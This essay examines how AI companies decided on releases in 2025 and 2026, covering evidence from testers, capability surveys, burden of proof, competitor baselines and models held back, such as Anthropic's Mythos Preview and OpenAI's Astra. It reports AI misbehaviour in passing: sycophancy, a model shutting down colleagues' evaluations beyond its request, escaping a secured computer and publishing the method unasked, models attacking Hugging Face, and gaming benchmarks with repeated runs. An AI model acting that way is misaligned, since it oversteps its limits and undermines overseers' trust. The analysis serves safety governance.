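The evidence that won the argument was weaker than it looked. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and its early assessment was that this had probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests also measured thumbs-up ratings, so the good result may have come partly from the model having learned to please users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and OpenAI used measures of deception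 and hallucination mainly to track progress.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI more or less agreed, and called the launch "the wrong call". But the testers had not identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about launches that turned out fine. If testers feel that something is slightly off before every launch, their doubts are poor evidence, even though they were right this time.

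Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial phase with volunteer users for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not specify how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch.

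### Tests that every new model passes

Laboratories have also come to depend on impressions because their models now pass the tests. A test can help rule out a capability only if the model fails it. For example, if a model cannot do a research task that takes an expert eight hours, it probably cannot replace a researcher. Researchers call the test saturated once the model can do the task, because the result no longer rules out that the model can do the whole job, and doesn't show that it can either.

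A model crosses the lower of Anthropic's two AI research thresholds if it can do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said that most of its automated tests of this ability no longer provided useful evidence for ruling it out. The model scored 0.612 on a set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out. With an experimental setup, it also made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic based its finding primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff.

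The survey asked whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, some of whom had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. Anthropic reported that they had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The system card's final count was that none of the 16 thought the model was likely to become such a replacement within three months.

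In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objects that the survey's lowest answer was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. The survey's title and wording might have nudged staff towards ruling out the possibility, and following up only the worrying answers could have biased the result in the same direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five people followed up, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people below 50% and one unclear answer.

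METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. That evidence came after the launch, and METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish the conclusion.

Anthropic admitted that it was unclear how far below the threshold the model was. It also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate Opus 4.6, which could let a misaligned model influence its own tests. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model with ASL-3 protections, but wrote that the system for deciding this had broken down and that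 every other company's system was worse.

Impressions became still more important with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its cyber abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments of what models can do "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". The model had beaten top human performance on all the automated research tasks. In a new survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of further work on its tools. This time Anthropic didn't ask them to clarify their answers, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

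By then Anthropic had dropped the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, two years of AI progress in a single year. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview fell short mainly because, in extensive internal use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The company described this as a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched their work. To explain the judgement, it published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model finished improving a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

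Some of the numbers suggested that AI might be speeding up its own development. Anthropic's combined measure of model ability had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts split the trend. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic replied that progress also depends on computing power, so doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw. It had also interviewed the people behind the recent improvements, who confirmed that they came from human research with little help from AI. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive.

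These arguments are plausible, and outside reviewers saw more detail than the public did. But a reader who doubts the officer's judgement has little to check it against. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was probably right about the threshold, though he was less confident than he would have liked, and he concluded that the assessment ultimately depends on trust. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

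### Who has to prove what

When evidence is this uncertain, the decision depends heavily on whether someone must show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI asked whether it should hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", which in effect left the testers to prove harm. Brundage complained about a similar burden of proof in the dispute over GPT-2. Anthropic's old RSP put the burden on the company instead.

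Opus 4.6 was an intermediate case. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold but still published a sabotage report, one of the two protections that crossing it would have required. The model already had the other, ASL-3 security, so this caution required little extra work. The case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if doubt had required a long delay.

Kaur bases the standard of proof on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, a company should release only when it puts the chance of danger below 1%. Suppose it starts with even odds that the failure rate is a dangerous 0.1% or an acceptable 0.05%. By Kaur's formula, it needs about 9,200 trials without a failure before release. If both rates are a thousand times lower, it needs about 9.2 million. Nobody can measure how many times worse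 one mistake is than the other, or say with confidence that even odds are the right starting point.

Strictly requiring proof of safety would block almost every powerful model, including very beneficial ones. But requiring proof of danger to stop a launch rewards companies for testing less, since a laboratory that tests for a week will probably find fewer problems than one that tests for two months, and can launch sooner. Putting the burden of proof on the developer removes that advantage, because gaps in the evidence then count against the launch. This is most justified when the company cannot undo the release, as with published weights. The case is weaker for an update like GPT-4o's, which OpenAI could withdraw within days, although users who acted on bad advice in the meantime could not always undo the result.

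### Which evidence predicts harm

Companies could settle part of this argument by recording the predictions from each kind of evidence before a launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards. Researchers at OpenAI have done this for ordinary misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the tools the model had used.

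They compared these simulations with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. When misbehaviour in a category covered by both methods became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulations had predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The standard test was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A test made of difficult prompts can still show how a model responds in hard cases, but here it was nearly useless for predicting whether a problem would grow.

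For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their simulation-based forecasts before looking at the real figures. The forecasts did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for calculator hacking, a kind of cheating that was 21 times as common in real use as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behave, and think that engineers can reduce them.

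The researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in about three or more of every 100,000 cases. A catastrophe would have to be far rarer than that, so the study gives little guidance on whether red-teaming, trials or staff impressions best predict one. The researchers still want traditional tests for rare dangers. Companies could at least check the accuracy of staff impressions by having testers write down a probability of serious trouble before each launch, which would show how many of their doubts are false alarms.

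For the rarest harms, laboratories can check whether their methods find deliberately planted dangers. Mowshowitz thinks fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through all of Anthropic's evaluations, and sees the company's own test with a deliberately misaligned model as confirmation. A laboratory could hide several such models among ordinary ones and ask different teams to find them, without telling them how many there are. The results would provide the two success rates required for Kaur's calculation, at least for the kinds of danger the laboratory knows how to plant.

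## How unlikely catastrophes get discounted

Suppose a model's test results make a catastrophe look very unlikely, but nobody can rule one out. The people deciding whether to release it must weigh a small, uncertain chance of an enormous loss against the drawbacks of waiting, which are certain. Studies of managers suggest that many would largely ignore the small chance.

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compares decision theory with what executives had told researchers about risk. It draws mainly on an earlier survey of 509 senior executives in Canada and the United States and on Shapira's earlier interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives. The executives were "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability, whereas in decision theory a manager weighs each possible outcome by its probability. They cared more about how much they could lose,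 and tended to ignore very unlikely events. They also sharply distinguished taking risks from gambling, because they expected a manager to improve the odds rather than accept them as a gambler does.

These findings are based on what executives said, mostly about ordinary business losses. Shapira later studied about 700 managers for a book, and its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, reports that the managers imagined possible scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. This is reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities, and the threat descriptions in AI safety frameworks are scenarios of this kind. But a manager can't tell from a scenario alone how much to spend on preventing it.

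Ignoring rare events can be rational for someone with limited time. Macrosynergy's *Why decision makers are unprepared for crises* summarizes a 2015 European Central Bank working paper by Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, who modelled managers who can process only a limited amount of information. In the model, an event half as likely as another deserves attention only if being unprepared for it would cause more than twice the loss. Managers pay even less attention when limited liability means they would not bear the full loss.

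Managers pay attention when a loss could ruin the company. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), a study of IT projects, describes a 1980 experiment in which 44% of managers became cautious once the researchers introduced a risk of ruin. It also describes research at six Philadelphia chemical companies that had reassessed rare accidents after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Managers there first asked whether an accident could destroy the company, then whether dealing with the risk appealed to senior management, and finally whether the company could afford it. An AI laboratory that reasoned this way would take the most care over disasters that people could trace to its model, and might take less over a biological attack where nobody could tell whether a model had helped, or which one.

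### Getting used to danger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how careful people can come to accept a growing danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but each time they analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. Eventually they came to expect damage that the original design did not allow. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and argued that it required nobody to break a rule or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The main criticism is that her account excuses the managers too easily. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the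 boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Those engineers had not come to see the danger as normal, so critics put more weight on schedule pressure and on who had the power to decide.

AI laboratories could drift in the way Vaughan describes if models keep approaching a warning level and nothing bad happens. Anthropic had a technical reason for changing the warning level in its virus trial in February 2026, and one adjustment is little evidence of drift. A long series of adjustments that all made models easier to release would be more worrying, even if each had a good reason.

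*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the *Challenger* decision with the risk from AI, and argues that people should take a warning seriously on less evidence when the possible disaster is very large. The paper responds to the objection that the *Challenger* engineers had evidence while AI's critics have only guesses. It argues that the difference is one of degree, because the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to rely on contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion. That is true, but the engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights. AI companies have comparable evidence that misuse filters fail, because people get past them all the time, but they have much less evidence about models escaping human control.

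### When the analysis could be wrong

Even a careful calculation of a tiny risk may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate is the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. The total probability has to include the chance that it is not:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

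The table applies the formula to a loss of $100 billion. The expected cost is the loss multiplied by its probability. A $100 billion loss is below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 |
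| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 1,000,000 | About $200,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 90,000 | About $1.1 million |
| 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | About $10 million |
| 10% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 | About $100 million |

Suppose a week's delay would cost the company $5 million in sales. If the managers assume the original estimate is correct, the delay costs more than it saves, even if it removes all of the risk. If they allow a 1% chance that the estimate is wrong, and a 1% risk if it is, the delay is worth its cost if it removes about half of the risk. An independent review that would catch nine out of ten mistakes could remove more than half. If the review found nothing wrong, the chance of error would fall from 1% to about 0.1%, and the expected cost from about $10 million to $1.1 million.

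The company may still refuse to delay, because a delay has obvious costs even when nobody can see the catastrophe it prevented. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a tendency to worry too much about losses that are certain and too little about uncertain ones, even when those are far larger. Its examples are public agencies' decisions about Cassini, a space probe that carried plutonium past the Earth, and about a particle collider in New York State. Limited liability also discourages delay. If the company could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost from a catastrophe would be about $1 million, so its shareholders would lose money on a delay that was worthwhile for everyone else.

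A 1% chance that a risk analysis is wrong is a plausible estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be seriously wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. A risk analysis can also fail in more than one way, because its background theory may be inadequate, its model of the situation may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculations. If the theory, model and calculations are each 99% likely to be right, the whole analysis is about 97% likely to be right.

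At a conference on global catastrophes, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites this as an example of a probability far smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Such an argument may still be excellent, but 10⁻⁴⁰ is not a sensible estimate of the total risk.

One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly any other value would be higher. A more serious problem is that the result depends on a guess at the probability of a catastrophe if the analysis is wrong, which nobody can measure. Changing that guess from 1% to one in 10,000 lowers the expected cost from about $10 million to about $200,000. The formula therefore can't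 quantify the risk, but it does imply that a company with a very low estimate should look for mistakes in the analysis instead of refining the estimate.

The reasoning also seems to let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* suggests checking the credibility of whoever raises the alarm, and adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues would accept a leftover chance of error if it is low enough for the stakes, and recommend reducing it with a second, independent argument. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both depend on the model not realizing it was being tested, the chance that both are wrong is much closer to 10%.

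### "Very low but not negligible"

AI companies seldom publish a probability like one in a million. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". A verbal grade avoids false precision, which helps when any number would be a guess. But one reader may take "very low" to mean one in 100 and another one in a million. For a $100 billion loss, the expected cost would be $1 billion on the first reading and $100,000 on the second.

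Words like "unlikely" also make it easy to confuse a low probability with a low risk. "Unlikely" describes both a 1% chance of losing a customer, which is trivial, and a 1% chance of a pandemic, which is an emergency. In Karnofsky's grey zone, where the evidence is inconclusive, "very low" may suggest that the company knows more than it does.

A verbal grade is adequate if the company explains what evidence would change it and what the company would do differently at the next grade up. "Not negligible" should mean that some precaution is still worth taking. If a company would release the model the same way whether the risk was "very low" or "low", the grade doesn't affect the decision.

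### Comparing the risk with rivals' models

A company can also discount a risk by counting only what its model adds to a baseline (the marginal risk), which is often easier to estimate than the total. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI paper, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 used competitors' models as the baseline, explicitly or by implication.

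| Company | How its framework compared risk with other models or tools, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards after a rival's release, if it announced the change and overall risk did not rise meaningfully |
| Google DeepMind | Could lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
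| Meta | Treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Considered help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic replaced its clause in the 2026 rewrite, but can still justify some risks by pointing to rivals.

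Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much justification for their clauses. Anthropic argued that if a rival had already released a dangerous model without protections, lowering its own would add only a little risk. OpenAI argued that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable. They also mention a motive that appears in none of the frameworks, which is that safeguards take time and money that a company may not want to spend if its rivals don't.

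To use the argument honestly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. All three are difficult to establish. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some of their safeguards secret. Optimism also makes the comparison harder, because people who know the average risk often believe that their own is below average. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, cites research that finds the same bias in firms.

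Even accurate comparisons with other models justify weaker safeguards only for some dangers. If a terrorist could already download an equally capable model with no protections, filters on a second model would achieve little, provided he knew about the first, could easily switch to it and would gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions usually hold. He may know only the more famous model or find the downloadable one hard to run, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

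The argument is strongest for theft. If anyone can legally download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing another company's weights, so Google DeepMind's clause on security is fairly sound in that case. The argument is weakest for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second careless chatbot puts more people at risk, however bad the first one is. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and they might also help each other.

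Meta's test has a different flaw. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can say the catastrophe would have happened without its own model. Williams and colleagues compare this excuse to the case of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its asbestos made no difference, but in some jurisdictions a court would hold all five liable.

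Competitor clauses can also make safeguards easy to loosen and unlikely to be tightened again. One careless developer can set the standard for the industry if others lower their protections to keep up. The "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about can happen even if no developer lowers its protections. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the risk left by the previous one, the total can reach about 2.6 times its original level after ten releases.

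OpenAI's rules partly guard against this. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to confirming rigorously that the danger has changed before it makes an adjustment, and to keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every company followed that rule, none could use a more careful rival as an excuse to lower its safeguards, but a single careless developer would still allow all the others to lower theirs almost to its level. OpenAI also uses two baselines. It decides which dangers to track partly by asking what people could do with tools available in 2021, and that baseline is fixed. But when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk from other companies' current models, so this second baseline rises as the industry takes more risk.

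Other industries routinely compare risks, but usually to prevent them from rising. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### Relying on a later withdrawal

A company may accept a risk because it expects to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. This plan works best when the company hosts the model, can recognize the harm quickly and can stop it before it becomes serious. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI hosted the model and mostly met the other two conditions, since it noticed the problem within days and restored the old version.

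Withdrawing a model offers much less protection against the dangers that OpenAI's safety framework covers. OpenAI tracks a harm under the framework only if its effects are immediate or cannot be remedied. Once someone has released a pathogen, switching off the model that helped them does not stop the pathogen from spreading. The company can still interrupt an attack in preparation, since a novice would probably need the model's help for weeks, but it has to notice in time. In 2018, Uber relied on a human safety driver to catch mistakes by its self-driving test car, and she looked up too late to prevent a fatal crash.

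Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy can train it further to remove its refusals. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing weights is therefore a change that can require a new safety review, and testers are asked to try this kind of retraining.

OpenAI applied these rules in the summer of 2025 to gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release until later that summer because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He said OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The company released the models on 5 August.

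Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" thresholds. It also found that the model added little to the biological abilities of models people could already download. Altman gave irreversibility as a reason for the July delay, which is good evidence that it can affect timing. But the delay lasted less than four weeks, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a long one.

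The comparison with other downloadable models also needs special care when the release is permanent. A company that lowers the safeguards on a hosted model because it misjudged a rival can later restore them, but it cannot recall weights it published on the same mistaken grounds. The next developer can then include the new model in the baseline for its own comparison.

### One release at a time

Companies usually decide on each release separately, so they may take on a total risk that nobody ever approved. If each release has an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty releases is almost 5%, which may be unacceptable even if the risk of each release looked acceptable.

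The true figure could be lower if the releases share the same possible weakness. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next, so the risks from fifty models with the same filters are not independent. If the filters work, they may work every time, but an undiscovered flaw would affect every model that uses them. A long run of safe releases might only mean that no attacker had found the flaw yet.

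Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people who treat every decision as unique make two opposite mistakes. They are too cautious about modest gambles, because they forget that wins and losses partly cancel out over many decisions. They are also too optimistic in their forecasts, because they concentrate on their plan and ignore how similar plans turned out. The first point is a reason for companies to be bolder about small, repairable harms, such as a model refusing too many innocent requests, but not about catastrophes, because the gains from many successful products would not offset the harm of a pandemic.

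Over-optimistic planners miss the minority of projects that go far over budget. Budzier and Flyvbjerg collected data on 1,471 IT projects worth $241 billion. About 77% stayed within a normal range and cost 3.6% more than planned on average. Another 17% were outliers with an average overrun of 197%. A manager who has seen five projects has about a 39% chance of having seen no outliers, and may then reasonably but wrongly conclude that big overruns don't happen.

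Without past catastrophes to study, AI companies could still check how often their own safety judgements were wrong. Each company could count the times it declared a safeguard adequate and then had to fix it, or approved an update and then withdrew it. If it had missed something serious in three of its last sixty launch assessments, about 5% would be a better starting point for Ord and colleagues' formula than a one in 1,000 chance that the next assessment was wrong. However, small mistakes may be more common than mistakes that could lead to a catastrophe.

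## Frontier models held back, narrowed or delayed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back launches or training runs in 2026 because of dangers they could not quantify. Four of these decisions can be reconstructed from the public record. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April and delayed training its next model in November. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August and cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Only the GPT-6 Astra decision clearly involved a written threshold.

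### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first had to decide whether its own staff could use Mythos Preview. Early in training, the company saw signs that the model would be much more capable than earlier ones. Until then, staff could use a new model once tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff often run models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves on the company's systems, where a misaligned agent could do damage. For the first time, Anthropic held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review.

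A team of specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the team replayed a week of real staff requests and looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests. It also tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and the model refused. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

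The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down all of their colleagues' similar evaluations too. In a test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was pursuing its assigned tasks by bad means and had no hidden goal. The company also admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it started using them.

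A day was too short for the review because the worst behaviour was rare and appeared mostly in long working sessions, which automated tests reproduce poorly. Limiting access to a small group also made the review less informative, since a few testers can't cover the variety of real use. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and run more of the tests inside the tools staff use.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive security work, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It did not plan to release the model to everyone. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for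 27 years. The same skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it.

According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research, and Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low in all of them. It thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model generally. The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk assessment, and *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that it did so too late.

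Anthropic's leaders made a major decision for reasons outside the company's framework. They were more cautious than its rules required, whereas critics who say that frameworks only record decisions usually have a reckless launch in mind.

The case also fits the view that frameworks change decisions. Version 2.2 of the RSP required only the biological protections, so if the RSP was driving the work, cyber protections should have come later, and they did. Anthropic had strong biological filters in May 2025. In June 2026, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone. But the lag also has a technical explanation. Cyber filters are harder to build because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the person wants to fix the flaw or exploit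 it.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The lost sales are harder to estimate. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, about five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Many ordinary customers might not have bought access to the model at that price anyway.

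Access widened in stages:

- On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in critical infrastructure.
- On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class for general use, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5.
- The US government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with the government's approval.
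- On 6 October, it opened three levels of access for which security professionals could apply.
- In November, it released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations only. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 only a week after stating that adequate safeguards did not yet exist. The most likely explanation is that the company settled for less precise filters. It had written that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards also affected harmless requests, which Anthropic expected to happen less often over time. If this explanation is right, Anthropic accepted needless interruptions for some customers so that it could launch sooner without weakening the protection.

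### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's decision about Astra came soon after other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July. In early August, OpenAI's evaluations and expert assessments showed a large improvement in Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework.

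A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company restarted a large run on 28 August.

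On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. It might have seen some of that material in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. OpenAI released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders afterwards.

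The process took 27 days from the first warning to release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and launch, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without the original launch date. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It warned that the safety checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work.

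### What the framework required for Astra

The framework's demands at the Critical level are short enough to compare with what OpenAI did.

| Requirement at Critical | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security | Paused work that did not meet its new rules, and continued some training and testing that did | Probably, on a narrow reading |
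| Have safeguards during development | Isolated the model, encrypted saved copies and monitored all its work with tools | Apparently |
| "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release | Trained the model to refuse more attacks, added live monitoring and limited advanced cyber access | OpenAI judged that it had |
| Leadership decides after the Safety Advisory Group's review | Announced that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient | Not clear from the announcement |

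Press accounts of the first requirement differ. Fortune reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a requirement to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. A strict reader could argue that OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August, because it was still defining the new security requirements in the following weeks. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt applies once a model has reached Critical, and that on 7 August it only suspected Astra had. The new requirements were in place by the time it confirmed this, so on this reading development never had to stop completely.

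That reply is correct about the wording, but the wording is weak because it lets a company end the halt by writing a standard and judging that its own work meets it. OpenAI had published the threshold in advance without settling the protections, so it had to write the standard while Astra's launch was pending. Karnofsky originally argued for such commitments on the grounds that a company could prepare its protections years before it needed them, but in this case the framework gave OpenAI a warning and little preparation.

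OpenAI began protecting Astra as a possibly Critical model 25 days before it confirmed the finding. Anthropic had similarly applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them.

It is harder to tell how much of this came from the framework and how much from the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the attack to strengthen its systems. So the two-week pause is poor evidence that the framework mattered.

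The monitoring rules are better evidence that a framework changed what a company did. After the attack, OpenAI required its new monitoring for training and evaluation with tools on every model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, it added a requirement for Astra alone that covered every use of the model with tools. The finding about the Critical threshold can explain this extra protection more easily than the attack, which had already happened and was common to all the models. OpenAI might have taken the same step without a named threshold, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without one, but this is still the clearest such evidence in any of the four cases.

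The attack also exposed a gap in the framework. Its strictest requirements for development start at the Critical level, and OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra, so the models that broke into Hugging Face caused serious trouble without triggering those requirements. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

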